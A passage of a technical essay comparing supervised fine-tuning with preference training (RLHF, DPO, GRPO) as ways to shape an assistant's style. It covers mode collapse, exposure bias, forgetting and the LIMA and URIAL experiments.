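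The annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They hardly agreed on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault. Even so, a developer who wants one style for all users can pool judgments of whole answers more easily than individual complaints.

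### How a 70% majority becomes nearly every answer

Pooling explains why a reward model represents majority taste, but not why the assistant would follow that taste almost every time. The explanation lies in the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, which is the reference model reweighted by e^(r/β). To see where that result comes from, write the objective for one prompt as

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

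where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), we can move the score inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) ]

The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so let Z be their total and let π*(y) be each of them divided by Z. The objective then becomes

β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is π* itself. For any two answers A and B, Z cancels:

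π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one terse and one warm, and half of a developer's writers would give each. A model that imitates the writers perfectly will answer warmly half the time, so users get one style or the other at random. Judges then compare the two answers and prefer the warm one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the warm answer's score is therefore higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The table shows how often the best possible policy would answer warmly with this majority and with a narrower one.

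| β | Warm answers if judges prefer warmth 70% of the time | Warm answers if they prefer it 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% |

At β = 1, the model is warm as often as the judges preferred warmth. At β = 0.1, the odds of a warm answer are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the writers' habits have little influence. If only a tenth of the writers had been warm, the odds would still be about 530 to 1, although at β = 1 the model would be warm only 21% of the time.

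GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers were equally likely before training, one that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that uniform output is the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better data or a better optimiser won't restore variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the pressure towards uniformity to the goal of maximising the average score, which the KL penalty only opposes.

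GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, under the formula, two answers with equal scores keep the same relative probability they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If judges don't care about a habit, such as preferring "however" to "but", it should therefore remain about as common as it was after SFT. Preference training can make style consistent only in the respects that judges reward or punish, knowingly or not.

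Real training may stop well short of this optimum. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, but at 4,800 to 1 a user would hardly notice. A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in this case, when rewards only mark an answer as valid or invalid, a small β drives the model towards a narrow set of valid answers.

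A 70% majority for warmth can mean that 70% of judges always prefer it, or that every judge prefers it in 70% of cases. Both cases produce the same pooled data and the same trained model, but in the first, 30% of users almost never get the style they want. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of judges disagree, standard RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude.

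That paper attributes the problem to the KL penalty, whose single weight controls both how close the policy stays to the reference model and how varied its output is. Its remedy is to use separate weights, β for closeness and α for variety. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α). With α = 1 and the even split above, the model would be warm 70% of the time however small β was.

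All of this applies to one prompt at a time. For the style to be the same across prompts, the reward model must favour the same style on all of them. If judges want warmth for a nervous user and brevity for someone who needs a Linux command, the best policy will reliably be warm with the first and brief with the second. *Llama 2* reports a similar pattern in 25 responses sampled for each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at a range of temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). Over successive rounds of RLHF, answers to factual prompts became more alike, while higher temperatures still produced varied answers to requests such as writing a poem. A possible reason, given the formula, is that one answer about a country's capital outscores all the others, while many different poems may score about equally well.

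### Do preference-trained models give less varied answers?

If the second explanation is right, SFT should preserve the variety of its examples and preference training should reduce it. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduces variety, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. More recent work shows that the training examples affect variety as much as the training method does.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied Olmo 3's answers were after each stage of training, using the intermediate models its developers publish. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used a separate model to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared the Think line of reasoning models, the Instruct line of chat models, and several RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement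 learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

| Line of models | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

In the Think line, SFT removed most of the variety and DPO removed little more. The SFT examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so there was little variety for imitation to preserve. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the second explanation.

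The Instruct line is more revealing because its SFT started from the Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on examples from a wider range of sources raised that to 62%, and DPO then lowered it to 39%. This is close to what the second explanation predicts, that imitation follows the mixture in its data and preference training narrows it. However, this is only one family of models, and both the data and the method changed at each stage.

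The 93% figure for RL-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning on human preferences would preserve variety. Most of the RL-Zero models were trained on problems whose answers a program can check, which provides little training in how to talk to people. On creative writing, they were about as varied as the base model but won only about half of their comparisons with it, whereas the final Think and Instruct models won over 97%.

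The loss of variety is less clear for style. Karouzos and colleagues found that wording often became more varied as meaning became more uniform. On story prompts, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while a measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The measure of meaning may respond to tone as well as content, so we can't tell from these results how much of the narrowing was in the model's manner towards the reader.

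Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, come closer to measuring style. Without changing the models' weights, they compared requests presented in the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, with the same requests presented as bare instructions. Across five models and nine tasks, the bare instruction produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for 1,024 random news headlines, the template produced almost only science stories, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics.

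With the template, news stories also varied less in length and number of sentences. The uniformity therefore seems to depend partly on cues that the model is acting as an assistant. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant", without the hidden markers, reduced variety substantially compared with the bare instruction. One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had no preference training but still showed the effect on eight of the nine tasks. On one set of story prompts, its variety was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without. A judge's score can't be the cause in that model, so repeated imitation in a fixed format must be able to narrow the output by itself.

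Losing variety does little harm if the lost answers were bad, which is how *Llama 2* describes the process. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety among answers of adequate quality, using 108 open-ended programming tasks, 100 creative-writing prompts and models at different stages of training. Preference-trained models often looked less varied on measures that ignored quality, but they produced more variety among good answers than SFT or base models did. In programming, their good answers were more alike than those of the other models, but they produced so many more of them that the total variety was still higher.

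SFT can also produce a very consistent default when all the examples point the same way. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each answer expressed one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. When trained with SFT on answers from only one side, three models came to choose that side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. The preference spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training, and to answers the models wrote in their own words. DPO and RLHF also moved the default towards the trained side, though the researchers tested each on only one model.

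The experiment is about values, but the same reasoning should apply to style, such as whether an assistant is terse or warm. The score is more useful when the examples and the judges are divided, because it can turn a moderate majority preference into a strong default without anyone choosing a style in advance. A developer whose examples are all warm can get a warm assistant without a score.

A strong default is a problem when a user wants something else. As training went on, the models in this experiment became worse at taking the opposite side when the prompt explicitly told them to, and in DPO and RLHF a weaker pull towards the reference model made this worse. In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly in place, so Dierking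 and colleagues think developers can treat the default and the lost ability as separate problems.

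## Third position: training on the model's own outputs

The third explanation is that most of RLHF's advantage comes from giving feedback on answers the model has just written. A model's bad habits show up in its own text, so feedback on text from other sources may never address them.

### What happens after the first slip

During SFT, the model predicts each token of an example from the example's earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. In use, the model predicts each token from what it has written so far. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

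Suppose a developer trains a model on warm replies to nervous users. Every example opens warmly, so the model learns only how to continue from a warm opening. In use, it occasionally produces a stiff phrase such as "With regard to your enquiry". It learned in pretraining that text usually keeps the same style, and no SFT example showed a reply that started stiffly and then warmed up. The model will probably continue in the stiff style, and each stiff sentence makes another more likely. The SFT loss can't measure this problem because it is computed only on the writers' text.

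Small error rates add up over a long reply. If the model has a 1% chance of slipping at each token, a 200-token reply has an 87% chance of at least one slip. A model that always recovers at once will write two bad tokens per reply on average. If every token after the first slip is also bad, the average rises to about 114 bad tokens. In RLHF, the model writes the stiff reply during training, and the reward model gives it a low score. This makes the stiff opening less likely, and if some replies recover from it and score higher, recovery becomes more likely.

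Using another model's answers as examples doesn't remove the mismatch. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classifies SFT as off-policy even when an earlier model generated the examples, because the current model didn't generate them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains much, because a language model normally can't delete what it has written. A robot that drifts off course can steer back, but a reply with a false claim in its second sentence will still contain that claim however it continues. The objection would be weaker for tone, since most readers would forgive one stiff sentence before a kind paragraph.

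### Two directions of KL divergence

The source of the text also determines which errors training penalises most. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to measure how far a policy π is from a target distribution π*:

- Forward: KL(π* ‖ π) = Σ π*(y) log[ π*(y) / π(y) ]
- Reverse: KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π*(y) ]

Lambert explains that the forward divergence averages over the target's answers, while the reverse divergence averages over the policy's own. The expected SFT loss is the forward divergence plus a term for the variety of the examples, which training can't change. The RLHF objective, as the previous section showed, is a constant minus β times the reverse divergence. The two methods also have different targets, since SFT trains the model toward the writers' distribution and RLHF trains it toward the reference model's distribution reweighted by the score.

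In this invented example, about half the target answers are brisk, about half are warm, and hardly any awkwardly mix the two. The model can't match the target exactly and can only learn one of two policies.

| | Brisk | Awkward mixture | Warm | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Committed policy | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

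Forward KL is lower for the spread policy. The committed policy almost never writes the brisk answers that make up half the target, and this alone adds 0.495 × ln 49.5, or about 1.93, to its forward KL. Reverse KL is lower for the committed policy. The spread policy writes awkward mixtures a third of the time, which adds about 1.17 to its reverse KL. Leaving out brisk answers has little effect on the committed policy's reverse KL, because it almost never samples them. Fitting examples is therefore called mode-covering, and optimising on the model's own samples is called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

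If the model could match the target exactly, both divergences would be zero at the same policy and the direction wouldn't matter. The uniformity that GX-Chen and colleagues describe comes instead from the RLHF target, which is itself concentrated on a few answers when β is small.

### Early tests, including one on length

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared PPO with DPO across many datasets. But the two methods differ in more than whose outputs they train on, so a gap between their results can't be attributed to that difference alone.

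Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared training methods more systematically. Some of their tests scored responses by length, which makes them more relevant to style than much of the later work. In one test, shorter answers always scored higher, and the starting model rarely wrote the best ones. Training on fresher samples shortened the answers faster, and DPO on fixed pairs did better than SFT on the preferred answers. Neither fresh samples nor contrast made much difference in another test, where the best answers had the dataset's average length, which the model already tended to produce.

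Sampling likely helps because it lets the model approach a rare style in stages. The model writes a few answers that are shorter than usual, training makes these more common, and the next batch contains some that are shorter still. Combining contrast with fresh samples worked best when the target was rare. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that sampling helps the model explore possible answers, while contrast gives a stronger signal about the answers it finds.

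This implies that preference training should have little advantage when SFT has brought the model close to the desired style. Later papers largely agree that training on a model's own outputs helps, but they disagree about why, and much of this work measures what a model forgets.

### What the model keeps

A model that learns a new task can lose old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some runs used SFT on worked answers, taken from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science. Others used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on correctness, and there was no KL penalty.

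Researchers trained dozens of models at different settings to find the best trade-off each method could reach between learning a new skill and keeping existing ones. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task's prompts, measured by KL divergence. A curve based on this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the model's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning seems to preserve old abilities by reaching solutions close to the starting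 model.

Their theory shows why sampling leads to nearby solutions. Suppose a share p of a model's answers are acceptable, and we keep only those. Each acceptable answer's probability is divided by p, and the KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is log(1/p), the smallest possible for a model that always gives acceptable answers. If 40% of a model's replies are already warm, making them all warm gives a KL divergence of about 0.92, and the warm replies keep their relative frequencies. Warm replies written by someone else may be just as kind but full of phrases the model seldom uses, so imitating them moves the model further from its original distribution.

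On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues also crossed own outputs with contrast:

| | No contrast | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | SFT on fresh correct samples | GRPO |
| Other models' answers | Ordinary SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

Both methods that used the model's own answers kept old abilities better than the two that used other models' answers, and contrast made little difference. A score for the whole answer can't explain the result either, because all four methods used answers checked for correctness. This is good evidence for the third explanation of forgetting, but it comes from one task and one small model, and a model can keep all its old abilities without learning a new style.

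In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested it on the other tasks as well as mathematics and safety. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in percentage points. The first number is the gain on the trained task, and the second is the average drop on the others, where a negative drop is an improvement.

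| Trained task | SFT on a 70B model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, only the correct ones contribute to the reward part of the update, so REINFORCE amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled from the current model. It learned much less than GRPO on Countdown but forgot just as little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval.

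### Why fresh samples already contain contrast

Methods that train only on a model's good answers appear to do without contrast, but a short calculation shows that they don't quite. Let p be the share of the model's own answers that are good. Let G be the average gradient of log π over the good answers, and B the average over the bad ones. Because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, the average over everything the model writes is zero:

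pG + (1 − p)B = 0

Solving for B and substituting gives

G = (1 − p)(G − B)

The left side is an SFT step on the model's good answers. The right side is a step towards the good answers and away from the bad ones, which has the same form as the bracket in the DPO gradient. So when a model imitates its own good answers, the update is contrastive on average even though the bad answers never enter the loss. Subtracting the group's average score, as GRPO does, makes the update less noisy but doesn't change its average direction for a given prompt.

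Swamy and colleagues use the same fact to analyze training with expert examples as the chosen answers and the model's current outputs as the rejected ones. They prove that with a linear loss, the expected update is exactly the same as in SFT on the expert examples. Using the model's own outputs as rejected answers therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over SFT.

The calculation also weakens the case against the first explanation. The experiment in *RL's Razor* suggests that training on fresh samples doesn't need explicit rejected answers, but such training still involves contrast. Ordinary SFT lacks a comparison with what the model would otherwise have written.

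The identity holds only for samples from the current model, which may be part of why stale samples work less well. For "Self-SFT", Chen and colleagues had the starting model write all the answers before training and kept only the correct ones. After training on MMLU this way, Llama 3.2 1B lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the 70B model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. In tests on two Qwen models, having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data left little or no forgetting and matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT.

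These results complicate the rule in *RL's Razor* that distance predicts forgetting. In the MMLU runs just described, Self-SFT moved the model less than ordinary SFT did but led to more forgetting. Across all the runs that Chen and colleagues checked, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

The paper's own explanation uses the two directions of KL divergence. In a simulation where the policy had a single peak, reverse KL caused more forgetting than forward KL, as one might expect from a mode-seeking objective, which abandons some peaks in favour of others. But when the policy had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, reverse KL moved the second peak to the target and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL stretched the second peak towards the target and took probability from the first. Language models presumably have many peaks, so the second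 simulation is probably closer to practice. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new target was far enough away.

Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring style with AlpacaEval.

| Win rate on AlpacaEval | Before | After IFEval | After MMLU | After Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 41.6% | 23.5% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 41.6% | 43.1% | 41.2% | 42.0% |
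| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 36.5% | 22.5% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, RL | 36.5% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 34.6% |

SFT on arithmetic puzzles made both models much worse at conversation. A developer who wants to teach an assistant something new without changing its manner therefore has good reason to train it on its own outputs. But the win rates don't separate style from content, and none of these runs tried to teach a new manner. If anything, the SFT runs changed how the models answered far too much.

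### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues ask why training on the model's own outputs would help. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model that scores the new samples learned from the same preference pairs that DPO could use directly, so sampling can't add any information about what people prefer. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

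In practice, online DPO outperformed offline DPO when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write short summaries. Both versions used the same loss, so only the data differed. Offline DPO used the original preference pairs. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on those original pairs picked the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

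They then tested several explanations:

- **More samples make the optimisation easier.** Adding prompts nearly tripled the online training data but hardly improved the result.
- **Reward models benefit from more varied data.** Online training still helped when all the original pairs came from one SFT model.
- **Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were also better at ranking familiar ones, so this only moves the question back a step.

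The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Judging may only require checking that the summary covers the main point and contains nothing made up, while writing requires getting every word right. DPO trains the policy, which writes the summaries, directly on the preference pairs. RLHF first trains a reward model to judge summaries, then searches only among the policies that the reward model would rate highly. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries, which supports this explanation.

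If this is right, online training should stop helping once writing is as simple as judging. With two-word summaries, it improved the win rate by only about one point. In another test, Swamy and colleagues scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human reference. Judging these summaries perfectly requires the reference, and writing a perfect one only requires copying it, so writing is as simple as judging. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

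These tests fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. The argument also assumes a fixed set of judgements. Developers who ask people to judge the newest model's answers do gain information, especially about habits the older model didn't have.

On this account, much of the advantage comes from scoring whole answers, and the policy learns the judge's standards by training on its own outputs. That favours a combination of the second and third explanations. It also suggests that the advantage should differ from one trait to another. Most people can recognise a comforting reply more easily than they can write one, so online training should help with warmth. It should help less with a rule such as "use three headings", which is about as easy to follow as to check.

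### Taking the ingredients apart

Off-policy DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses that it didn't write itself. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, found improvements in 10 of 14 settings when EuroLLM-9B trained on pairs of its own answers. When it trained on pairs written by a smaller model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly worse. The smaller model's pairs improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings, so they weren't simply bad, but they may still have been less useful for training a 9B model.

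DPO on aya-3B's pairs beat SFT on off-policy answers and caused no catastrophic forgetting. Contrast therefore helps somewhat even when the model trains on answers it didn't write, as Geng and colleagues' experiments with weak models' answers also suggest. This result seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, where SimPO on other models' answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. One possible reason is that DPO measures changes from a reference model, which holds the policy back, while SimPO doesn't use one.

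Rejection sampling followed by SFT does the reverse, training a model on its own outputs without explicitly contrasting better and worse ones. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used it to shorten mathematical reasoning, so unlike most work in this area, it measured a trait related to style. A model wrote eight answers to each question, and SFT used only the correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens. When the model kept writing new answers as it trained, its answers to a set of maths problems quickly became shorter and its accuracy held up. When it trained on a fixed batch made by the same procedure, with the same total number of questions, its answers became only a little shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.

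So a model can learn brevity without any rejected answers in the loss, provided the samples are fresh. The rule for keeping answers still applied to the whole answer, so this result doesn't count against the second explanation. Shorter reasoning is also easier to train than tone or layout, because a program can measure length exactly and the starting model already writes some short solutions.

On-policy distillation gives per-token feedback on the model's own outputs. The model, here called the student, writes a reply, and a teacher model calculates how probable it finds each of the student's tokens. The feedback on a token is

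log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The average of this over the student's replies is minus the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, so training is mode-seeking. It also directly addresses exposure bias. If the student opens stiffly, a warm teacher will still assign a higher probability to a kind next sentence than to another stiff one, so the student learns to follow its own stiff opening with a kind sentence. Tajwar and colleagues cite a 2023 recipe of this kind by Agarwal and colleagues, and *CroCo* cites 2026 work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which self-distillation let a model keep learning without forgetting.

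If distillation made a student model's tone as consistent as RLHF does, the student could be trained for consistent tone without scores on whole responses. But this wouldn't show that such scores are unnecessary altogether, because the teacher may have acquired its tone through preference training.

*One-Token Rollout* (2025) tests a smaller change to SFT. At each position in an example answer, the current model samples candidate tokens, which are rewarded according to the example's token. If a match earned 1 and anything else 0, the expected update would be the ordinary SFT update multiplied by the probability the model already gave the correct token. A token with a probability of 0.5 would then have fifty times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01, so training would mostly strengthen wording the model was already likely to produce. The paper reports better generalisation than ordinary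 SFT. The preceding text still comes from the example, so the model never continues from its own mistakes, and the improvement can't come from learning to recover from them.

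## Fourth position: well-chosen examples are enough

The first three explanations all assume that preference training can shape style better than SFT can. Sceptics doubt this because a base model has already been trained on a vast number of patient, friendly and well-organised answers. They think it only needs to learn which kind of text to produce, and a small set of good examples should be enough to teach it that.

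Whether they are right depends on what it means to say that SFT doesn't shape style reliably. It could be a claim about:

- ability: SFT can't give a model a chosen style at all
- consistency: SFT can give a model the style, but the model departs from it more often
- cost: SFT needs examples that nobody can cheaply write

Evidence against one of these claims often leaves the other two standing.

### LIMA's thousand examples

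*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of the sceptical view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, all the training that turns it into an assistant) mainly selects a format.

To test this, the researchers ran SFT on LLaMA 65B with 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing dataset. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. They used only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any in the first person so that the rest would sound like an assistant.

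Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. The table shows how often they preferred LIMA's answer or saw no significant difference.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or equal |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

The comparison used products from April 2023, so it is out of date. It also can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because each rival had its own base model and training data. But it counts against the claim about ability, since people often liked the answers of a model with no preference training as much as those of RLHF models.

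The smaller experiments had better controls. With a 7B model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the helpfulness grade ChatGPT gave the model's responses by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many filtered answers made no difference. Adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised LIMA's share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations could hardly have taught the model to converse from scratch, so this result supports the hypothesis.

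### Which words alignment changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they checked where the base model ranked the chat model's token, given the same preceding text.

The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining "shifted" tokens were mostly words that set a reply's manner, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and they were more common near the start of the reply. The base model would also have chosen most of the tokens in factual details. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had only been through SFT, also had few shifted tokens, and many of them were the same words. By this measure, SFT and RLHF change much the same part of a reply.

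A small share of tokens can still make a large difference. A shifted token, meaning one outside the base model's top three choices, has a probability of at most one in four. If 12 tokens of a 200-token reply (6%) are shifted, the base model would write that exact reply at most once in 4¹² (about 17 million) attempts, even if it were certain of every other token. The test also gives the base model the chat model's words at every step, so it measures whether the base model can continue an assistant's reply, not whether it would begin one.

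Another reason not to read too much into the count is that a low count doesn't mean training had little effect. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same measure to training on mathematics and code, where GRPO shifted fewer tokens than SFT although both methods worked.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get a base model to begin like an assistant without training it. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, made up of general instructions and three example exchanges. The example answers engage with the question, list the main points and close with a friendly summary. GPT-4 graded the model's responses for engagement on a scale from 1 to 5.

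| Base model | With URIAL | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.65 | 4.70 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | 4.74 | 4.47 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.85 | 4.75 (RLHF) |

With plainly written examples and no instructions, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.23. The style of the examples probably accounts for most of the difference, judging by later tests in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). The written instructions had no clear effect in those tests. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored by an AI judge, Mistral 7B scored 6.99 out of 10 with the full prompt and 6.94 with the example questions removed. The score fell to 4.13 when the researchers paired the questions with answers from unrelated categories, whose style didn't fit.

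An experiment in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) used even less guidance. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer, but whenever it was unsure how to continue, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and a few were enough to narrow the base model's later choices to about the same range as an aligned model's.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner

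The strongest evidence that SFT can transfer a style comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitation models hadn't gained ChatGPT's knowledge. On a test of factual questions, LLaMA 13B's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The raters had often missed errors in answers that sounded confident and looked well organised.

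Gudibande and colleagues measured how much of the style had carried over by comparing each copy's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time, because even a perfect copy couldn't be expected to match ChatGPT better than ChatGPT matched itself. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the base model and this upper limit SFT closed.

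| Measure | Base LLaMA | SFT, 20M tokens | SFT, 150M tokens | ChatGPT again | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

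These results make it hard to maintain that SFT can't instil a style. They also count against the claim about consistency, because the copy matched ChatGPT's use of lists almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT did. They give less support to the view that a thousand examples are enough. The copy picked up the tone within 20 million tokens, but its use of lists was still improving at 150 million, about 200 times the size of LIMA's training set.

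### Where the examples got their style

Defenders of preference training can reply that it finds a style people like, which SFT can only pass on. ChatGPT had already been trained with RLHF, so a model that imitates it picks up habits that human judges shaped. The same applies to URIAL, because Lin and colleagues modelled its example answers on ChatGPT's. They presume that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from a reward model trained on human feedback.

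Anyone who gives this reply accepts that SFT can teach a model a style. SFT works the same way whoever wrote the answers, so if a model can learn a style from ChatGPT's answers, it should also be able to learn it from a person who writes that way. LIMA is better evidence for the sceptics because its examples didn't come from a chat model.

Even so, LIMA depended on people judging whole answers. Stack Exchange users had voted for the answers that went into the training set. Zhou and colleagues also couldn't use the training objective to decide when to stop, because the model got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen while the answers it wrote itself got better. They chose the final version by hand, using 50 development prompts. A sceptic can fairly say that this is just what "well-chosen" means, and that a vote on a forum is not preference training. The disagreement is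 then about the stage at which people's judgements should be used, and we still need to explain why those judgements help. Rejection sampling also falls between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but there the model writes the candidate answers.

Inheritance is probably harder to rule out for newer models. ChatGPT's answers were already common on the web in 2023, so base models trained since then may have learned its style in pretraining. If a recent base model needs only a few examples to sound like an assistant, this earlier exposure may be part of the reason.

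### Does the style hold?

The sceptics' evidence on consistency is weaker. Zhou and colleagues admit that LIMA is less robust than commercial models and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a poor answer. Zhao and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they tested URIAL on more base models.

| Model | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 |
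| Llama 2 70B, official chat version | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Llama 3 70B, official chat version | 8.96 | 8.51 |
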